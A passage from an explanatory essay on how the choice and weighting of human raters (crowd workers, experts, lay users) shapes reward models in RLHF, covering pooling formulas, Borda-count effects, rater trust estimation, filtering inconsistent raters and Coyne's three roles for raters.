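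The human-trained model had an advantage, however, because Arena's visitors also supplied the test labels. A reward model trained on Gemini's choices might have outperformed it on a test that used Gemini's labels. Comparing lawyers with engineers would raise the same problem, because a test based only on lawyers' choices would favour the lawyer-trained model.

### Rewards from edits and rubrics

Pairwise choices may not be the best way to capture what specialists know. If an editor replaces a cliché with a precise image, the edit shows what was wrong and how to fix it. Researchers can turn the edit into a preference label by treating the edited passage as better than the original. Because the two passages have mostly the same content, the label gives more information about the writing than a choice between two unrelated stories would.

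*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) describes reward models trained on preferences from edits. The models reached 74% accuracy on a writing-quality benchmark, well above existing methods, and a study with nine professional writers supported the results. The researchers still consider the text they produced with these models far from expert quality.

The 74% score suggests that edits are useful training data, but it doesn't measure how much an editor's profession contributes. To measure that, researchers would have to ask professional writers and other people to edit the same passages, then train a reward model on each set of edits. Fiction would be a promising place to look for an effect, because creative writers and general readers judged it so differently.

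Rubrics also let specialists contribute more than a choice between answers. A physician could write five criteria for an answer about a child's fever, including whether it names the symptoms that require urgent care. A grading model would check each criterion, and an answer that met four of the five would earn a reward of 0.8. Gehrmann describes rubric scoring as a popular way to give a model more detailed feedback, and notes that using several signals can reduce the problems of optimizing a single one.

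A physician's rubric might improve a model because physicians know which symptoms matter, or because five specific criteria give more information than one overall choice. Comparing the rubric with crowd raters' pairwise labels would not separate these explanations. A fair comparison would use a rubric of the same length that crowd raters wrote for the same question, with the same grading model applying both rubrics.

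### An experiment that changes only the raters

In the ideal test, two groups would judge the same answers, and each group's labels would train a separate reward model. Researchers could already run part of this test with an existing dataset, MultiPref. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that it has 10,461 comparisons on 5,323 prompts, each comparison labelled by two crowd workers and two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. The four raters judged independently, according to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025).

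The standard combined label is a majority vote of all four people, which hides any difference between the two groups. *ResponseRank* excludes the longest texts and sets aside 2,000 comparisons for testing, which leaves 7,846 for training. About 26% of individual labels are ties. If both groups call ties equally often, separating the groups would give around 11,600 usable labels from each.

Both reward models should start from the same language model and train with the same settings, and the researcher should test each one on new labels from both groups. The figures in this table are hypothetical.

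| | Accuracy on crowd labels | Accuracy on expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on crowd labels | 72% | 66% |
| Trained on expert labels | 68% | 74% |

Each reward model does better than the other on labels from the group it was trained on, by four points for the crowd and eight for the experts. Training on the other group's labels therefore lowers the score by six points on average. Using both test sets matters because experts may just be more consistent. Consistent labels are easier to predict, so a test on expert labels alone could raise both models' scores without showing any difference in what the groups prefer.

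A test with 1,500 usable comparisons could detect a gap of this size. If the two reward models disagreed on a fifth of those comparisons, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about 1.2 percentage points. The researcher should also split each group's raters in half at random, train a reward model on each half and measure the gap between the two models. The gap between crowd workers and experts would have to exceed these gaps within each group, with the amount of data held equal.

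New data would allow better controls than MultiPref's. Both groups of raters could have the same instructions, pay, time limits and access to web search, and give the same number of labels per pair. The researchers should also treat ties and outlying ratings the same way for both groups, and keep the original ratings. Otherwise, the effect of a vendor's habits or a data-cleaning rule could again be mistaken for an effect of expertise.

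The next step would be to train a language model against each reward model, using the same prompts and number of steps. People outside both groups should compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and specialists should check the facts against reliable sources. Several training runs for each group would show how much the results vary by chance. A two-point difference in a reward model's accuracy might have no visible effect on the answers, or it might grow, as the preference for length did at NVIDIA.

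Even a clear result from MultiPref would show only the effect of graduate training, not occupation. To test the effect of occupation, researchers would need lawyers and engineers to judge the same legal, engineering and everyday answers. If the two groups' reward models differed only on legal and engineering questions, the likely reason would be knowledge of the field. If they also differed on everyday questions that both groups understood equally well, and the difference persisted among people of similar age, gender and country, that would be much stronger evidence that occupation itself changes the training signal.

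## Combining labels from groups that disagree

If two groups of raters want different things from an answer, a developer who trains one reward model on both needs a way to weigh their preferences. Pooling all the labels in one dataset weights each group by the number of labels it supplies, often without anyone having chosen that rule.

### How the mix of raters decides the winner

Suppose that experts supply a share *w* of the labels on a pair of answers and choose answer A at a rate of $p_E$, while everyone else chooses it at a rate of $p_G$. The pooled rate is the weighted average:

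$$p = w\,p_E + (1 - w)\,p_G$$

With only these two answers, a Bradley–Terry fit scores A higher whenever *p* is above 50%. If both groups are on the same side of 50%, the mix of raters changes only the size of the gap. If they are on opposite sides, the winner changes when the experts' share reaches

$$w^* = \frac{p_G - 0.5}{p_G - p_E}$$

In the fiction experiment, experts chose the prompted models' passages about 27% of the time and general readers about 57%. If the two groups' labels are pooled, the AI passages lose their majority once experts supply more than about 23% of the labels, which is (57 − 50)/(57 − 27). They win 51% of the choices when experts supply 20% of the labels, and 48% when experts supply 30%. The mix of experts and general readers a developer hires could therefore determine which kind of prose a reward model favours, even if each group's tastes stay the same.

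Chakrabarty and colleagues had three experts and 19 general readers judge the quality of each pair of passages, so experts supplied 14% of the labels. Pooling the labels would give the AI passages a 53% majority. Using seven experts per pair instead of three would reverse that result.

The 23% threshold is approximate, because general readers chose AI between 50% and 62% of the time, depending on the model. At 50%, adding any expert labels would give the human writers a majority, while at 62% experts would have to supply about a third of the labels, assuming they still chose AI 27% of the time. For the fine-tuned models' passages, no mix would change the winner, because both groups preferred the AI text.

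### Borda count and unrecorded occupations

With three or more answers, the pooled ranking can differ from what most raters prefer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study "hidden context", which is anything that affects raters' choices but is not an input to the reward model. A rater's identity is one of their examples, and an unrecorded occupation also fits the definition.

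They prove that Bradley–Terry training on such data ranks answers by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating each of the other answers:

$$B(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \text{ beats } b)$$

Suppose a tenant asks whether to withhold rent over a broken boiler. Answer A explains how, B also lists the exceptions, and C only recommends seeing a lawyer. Engineers supply 60% of the labels and rank the answers A, B, C. Lawyers supply 40% and rank them B, C, A.

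| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Answer A beats each of the others by 60% to 40%, but answer B has the highest Borda count. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these figures scores B about 0.3 above A, so it predicts that 58% of raters will choose B over A, when only 40% do. A would have won if the developer had never shown answer C. Lawyers need to supply only a third of the labels for B to win when C is included, but half when it is not.

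*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats this as a known failure of Borda count, which can reject an option that beats every other option head-to-head. In this example, the result is arguably a good compromise, because no group ranks B last. But the developer didn't choose that compromise and may not know that it depends on answer C.

Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the engineers falsely ranked B last, B's count would fall to 40% and A would win with 60%. Individual raters are unlikely to plan this, but members of a profession who all benefit from referrals could have the same effect without coordinating.

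A rater's choice between two answers also doesn't show how strongly the rater prefers one to the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose customers mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth −1 to 80% of customers and +20 to the rest. Its average value is +3.2, but 80% of the labels favor answers that omit it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover such averages from comparisons alone, even with an unlimited number of them.

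They also identify a case in which pooling is harmless. If raters' deviations from the average are random and follow the same distribution for every answer, the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average value. Haste might produce such deviations, but a profession's preference for caution would not, because it raises the value its members give every cautious answer and lowers the value they give every blunt one.

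The theorem assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers is equally likely to appear. Dai and Fleisig (2024) warn in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that results from voting theory need adjustment before they apply to RLHF. An election has a fixed list of candidates, but a language model can write an enormous number of answers, and the answers raters see change as the model does. Borda count is therefore a guide to how pooling behaves, but it may not predict a particular training run exactly.

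### Routing prompts and recording occupations

A developer can avoid much of the conflict by sending each prompt to raters who work in the relevant field. If lawyers label all the legal prompts, the reward model can learn to apply lawyers' standards to prompts with legal wording, even if nobody records the raters' occupations.

Routing makes most sense when experts are much more accurate than crowd raters. If raters make independent errors, the best weight for each vote is the logarithm of the odds that the rater is right. An expert who spots a flaw 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and a crowd rater who spots it 55% of the time gets 0.2. One expert should prevail unless the crowd's margin against the expert is at least 11 votes. If the crowd raters share a misconception, their errors are not independent, and even a larger margin is weak evidence that they are right.

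Routing each prompt to one profession gives that profession control over everything in the answer, including its tone and length. It also works badly for questions that span two fields, such as one about compensation for a back injury, which is both medical and legal. And if the groups never judge the same prompts, the developer can't measure how much they differ, so it would be sensible to send a small sample of prompts to every group.

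Training a separate reward model on each group's labels preserves each group's standard. Siththaranjan and colleagues examined the drawbacks of pooling labels using Anthropic's public data, in which some labels record the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one. They trained one reward model on each kind of label and a third on both, then tested all three on replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

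| Training labels | Preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model performed worse than each specialized model on that model's own task. The two sets of labels followed different instructions, so the experiment shows how much pooling conflicting standards can reduce performance, but it doesn't measure how much the raters' occupations matter.

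The developer must still combine the separate scores, because training needs one number per answer. Averaging them favours the more decisive group. In the fiction case, the experts' choices imply a gap of 1.0 in favour of the human passage, while the general readers' choices imply a gap of 0.28 in favour of the AI passage. An equally weighted average therefore favours the human passage.

A reward model that takes each rater's occupation as an input can learn several standards. "Jury learning", a 2022 method that Coyne (2026) describes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, models each rater individually. The developer then chooses whose predicted judgments count and in what proportion, for example six physicians and six patients. This lets the developer set the share *w* directly instead of leaving it to depend on who was recruited.

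The benefit depends on how well the recorded trait predicts ratings. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), the same 100 people rated the harmfulness of each of 150 prompts. More educated raters gave lower harm scores on average, but demographic and psychological traits together explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings. Allowing traits to interact, so that education could matter more for some people than others, raised this to 6.9%. Features of the prompts explained 27.3%. Tailoring AI models to individual raters still improved predictions significantly. The study recorded ten demographic traits, but not occupation.

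If nobody recorded the relevant trait, a developer can still look for signs that raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that estimate a range of possible scores for each answer. Using a low score from that range cut one such model's preference for harmful replies from 32.1% to 13.4% without reducing its accuracy on helpfulness. This method can flag an answer that divides raters, but it can't identify the groups on each side.

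### Estimating each rater's reliability

A developer can also try to learn from the labels themselves which raters to trust. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adds a trust value for each rater, $\alpha_k$, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(\text{rater } k \text{ prefers A to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_k (r_A - r_B)}}$$

If answer A scores 1.1 higher than the other answer, a rater with a trust value of 1 is expected to choose A 75% of the time, as in the ordinary formula. A rater with a value of 0 is expected to choose at random, so the method ignores that rater's labels. A rater with a value of −1 is expected to choose A only 25% of the time, so the method treats each of that rater's labels as a preference for the other answer.

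The method learns the scores and trust values together. A rater's trust value rises when their choices agree with the current scores and falls below zero when their choices consistently oppose the scores. But reversing the sign of every score and trust value leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the labels can't show whether the majority is right and the minority hostile, or the other way round.

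Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by starting with equal trust in every rater and equal scores for every option, so the majority determines the initial direction. The method found the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable simulated raters and one who systematically reversed the correct choices, but it found the wrong direction every time with one reliable rater and three hostile ones. The team also trained simulated robots on feedback from simulated raters. In one task, where a hostile rater supplied a quarter of the feedback, a robot arm succeeded about 85% of the time, close to the result of training on the true reward.

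### When a dissenting expert looks hostile

When hostile raters outnumbered the reliable one, the method treated the reliable rater as the hostile one. The same could happen to human experts who are right when most raters are wrong. If a pool had nine general readers for every trained writer, and each group chose between human and AI passages as it did in the fiction experiment, 54% of the pooled labels would favour AI. The method would then start by favouring AI, and the writers would appear hostile.

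The writers are also the more decisive group, and the method sets the largest trust value, ignoring its sign, to 1. The best fit consistent with the majority's direction gives the writers a trust value of −1, the general readers 0.28, and the AI passage a lead of 1.0. With that lead, the reward model reverses the writers' strong preference for human prose and predicts that the AI passage will win 73% of the time, although neither group chose it that often.

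That calculation assumes the groups disagree in the same way on every pair. If experts disagree with the crowd only on the 30% of pairs that contain a subtle flaw, their overall trust should stay positive. But suppose the scores follow the crowd's view, all the score gaps are equal, and typical crowd raters agree with the scores on 85% of pairs while experts agree on 70%. The experts then get about half as much trust as the crowd raters, even if they are right about every flaw. In the simulations, raters who reversed their choices only some of the time also ended up with trust values near or slightly above zero.

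A dissenting expert minority could therefore look unreliable or hostile, depending on how often it dissents. The developer could check whether the distrusted raters agree with one another. The writers agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. Careless raters are unlikely to agree like this, though hostile ones might.

A better safeguard is to include some independently checked answers, such as doses verified against an official formulary, and to base trust in raters on how well they agree with those answers. Estimating trust separately for each field would also help, because a physician who disagrees with the crowd about poetry may still be right about drugs. Hosseini and colleagues suggest both outside checks and trust that varies with context as future work. Until a developer has such checks, reversing human raters' labels seems unwise.

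### Removing inconsistent raters

Removing raters who contradict themselves can change the labels, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, although it appears more neutral than removing those who disagree with the majority. In one dataset, a person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rater gave two similar requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor harmfulness scores of 100 and 0.

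In the PluriHarms ratings, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.19 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would therefore raise the average by about 6.6 points. Because the less consistent raters were also more permissive, their inconsistency was not just random error that would average out.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering raters changed the majority verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of prompts. This figure seems to combine two comparisons. Using only the more consistent raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and using only the less consistent ones changed it on 11, for a total of 28, or 18.7%. If so, removing inconsistent raters changed 11.3% of verdicts. That is still a substantial effect, though the dataset deliberately contains many borderline prompts, whose verdicts change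 easily. Selecting random halves of the raters would show how many verdicts change by chance.

The measure of inconsistency may also penalize careful judgment. It compares how much a person's scores vary within a topic, such as child safety, with how much they vary across randomly chosen prompts. A rater who gives every child-safety prompt a 90 and every privacy prompt a 20 therefore looks perfectly consistent. Raters look inconsistent if they distinguish dangerous from innocent questions within each topic, as a specialist in child protection should.

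Education did not predict inconsistency in this data. The researchers did not test occupation, and they leave open whether filtering raters improves reward models. A developer who wants to filter raters would do better to show them identical items more than once, because different scores for the same answer can't reflect a fine distinction between answers.

### Three roles for raters

Whether a developer should discount a dissenting rater depends on why the developer asked for their judgment. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They can apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide, in which case the designers can overrule any label they think is wrong. They can give evidence about facts or a community's views. Or they can hold authority, so that their decision counts even if the designers disagree, because they represent the public.

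Each of Coyne's roles implies a different weight for experts. The table applies the roles to three questions: whether a dose is correct, whether a passage has the right style, and whether a chatbot should discuss assisted dying.

| Role of raters | Medical fact | Prose style | Moral question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | High, if the designers want the correct dose | High only if the designers share the experts' taste | None beyond skill at applying the designers' policy |
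| Giving evidence | High, in line with their accuracy | The same as any reader's, if the question is what readers like | High on the likely consequences, ordinary on community standards |
| Holding authority | The same as any citizen's | The same as any citizen's | The same as any citizen's |

Coyne recommends evidence for medical facts, mainly extension for style, and authority for politically controversial questions. This division is plausible, since the safety of a dose doesn't depend on a representative vote, and a company has a legitimate interest in how its product writes. Physicians know more about prognosis and pain relief, but this doesn't settle whether a chatbot should discuss assisted dying. The three psychiatrists' different outlooks also suggest that professional training may not produce a common view.

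Choosing a role largely determines *w* in the pooling formula. A literary magazine that wants to extend its editors' taste could set the experts' share near 100%, and its model would favour the human passages. A mass-market publisher that wants to learn what readers enjoy would count trained writers only in proportion to their small share of the audience, so its model would favour the AI passages.

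A rater's role also determines which quality checks make sense. Raters who act as an extension of the designers can be tested against the designers' own answers. Agreement among raters is a useful check when they are giving evidence about a fact. But a representative public should be expected to disagree about morality, so removing dissenters would defeat the purpose of asking them. Coyne also warns that vague instructions leave raters to guess their role, so one may apply company policy while another gives a personal opinion.

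Authority is the hardest role to justify in practice. Coyne argues that a group of raters can have authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to respect their decisions. Neither an open online pool nor a panel of professors is such a sample. The developer also chooses the questions and can change the system later.

Coyne's main recommendation is to collect separate labels for separate qualities, each with its own raters, instructions and checks. This could let experts judge facts without giving them control over everything else. It would cost more, and Coyne acknowledges that someone must still decide how to weigh the qualities when they conflict.

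### When lay users should decide

Many people who ask specialist questions are not specialists. In Scale's data, professionals wrote only a small share of the health and legal prompts. A physician can check whether an explanation of a diagnosis is correct but cannot easily judge whether a worried patient will understand it. Patients' ratings are direct evidence of whether they understand. The empathy study provides some support for this, because crowd raters matched recipients' feelings about replies better than communication scholars did.

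Lay people may also notice harms that professionals overlook. Coyne cites the argument that the people in a situation are often best able to foresee how a decision will hurt them. A benefits adviser might approve an answer that tells a claimant to attend an office in person, while a claimant who uses a wheelchair might see that the answer is useless. Finding such harms requires a varied group of users, since a simple majority could outvote the people most affected, as in the Pell Grant example.

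But users can approve of answers that would harm them. Suppose patients supply 90% of the labels and choose a clearly written answer that recommends a dangerous dose 60% of the time, while physicians supply 10% and choose it 5% of the time. The dangerous answer then gets 54.5% of the pooled labels.

A developer could prevent this by asking the groups different questions in sequence. Physicians would first reject answers with dangerous errors, and patients would then choose the clearest and most useful of the rest, so physicians would have no extra say over tone. This division would be harder to maintain when a simplification makes an answer clearer but slightly less accurate, and both groups would need to judge those cases together.
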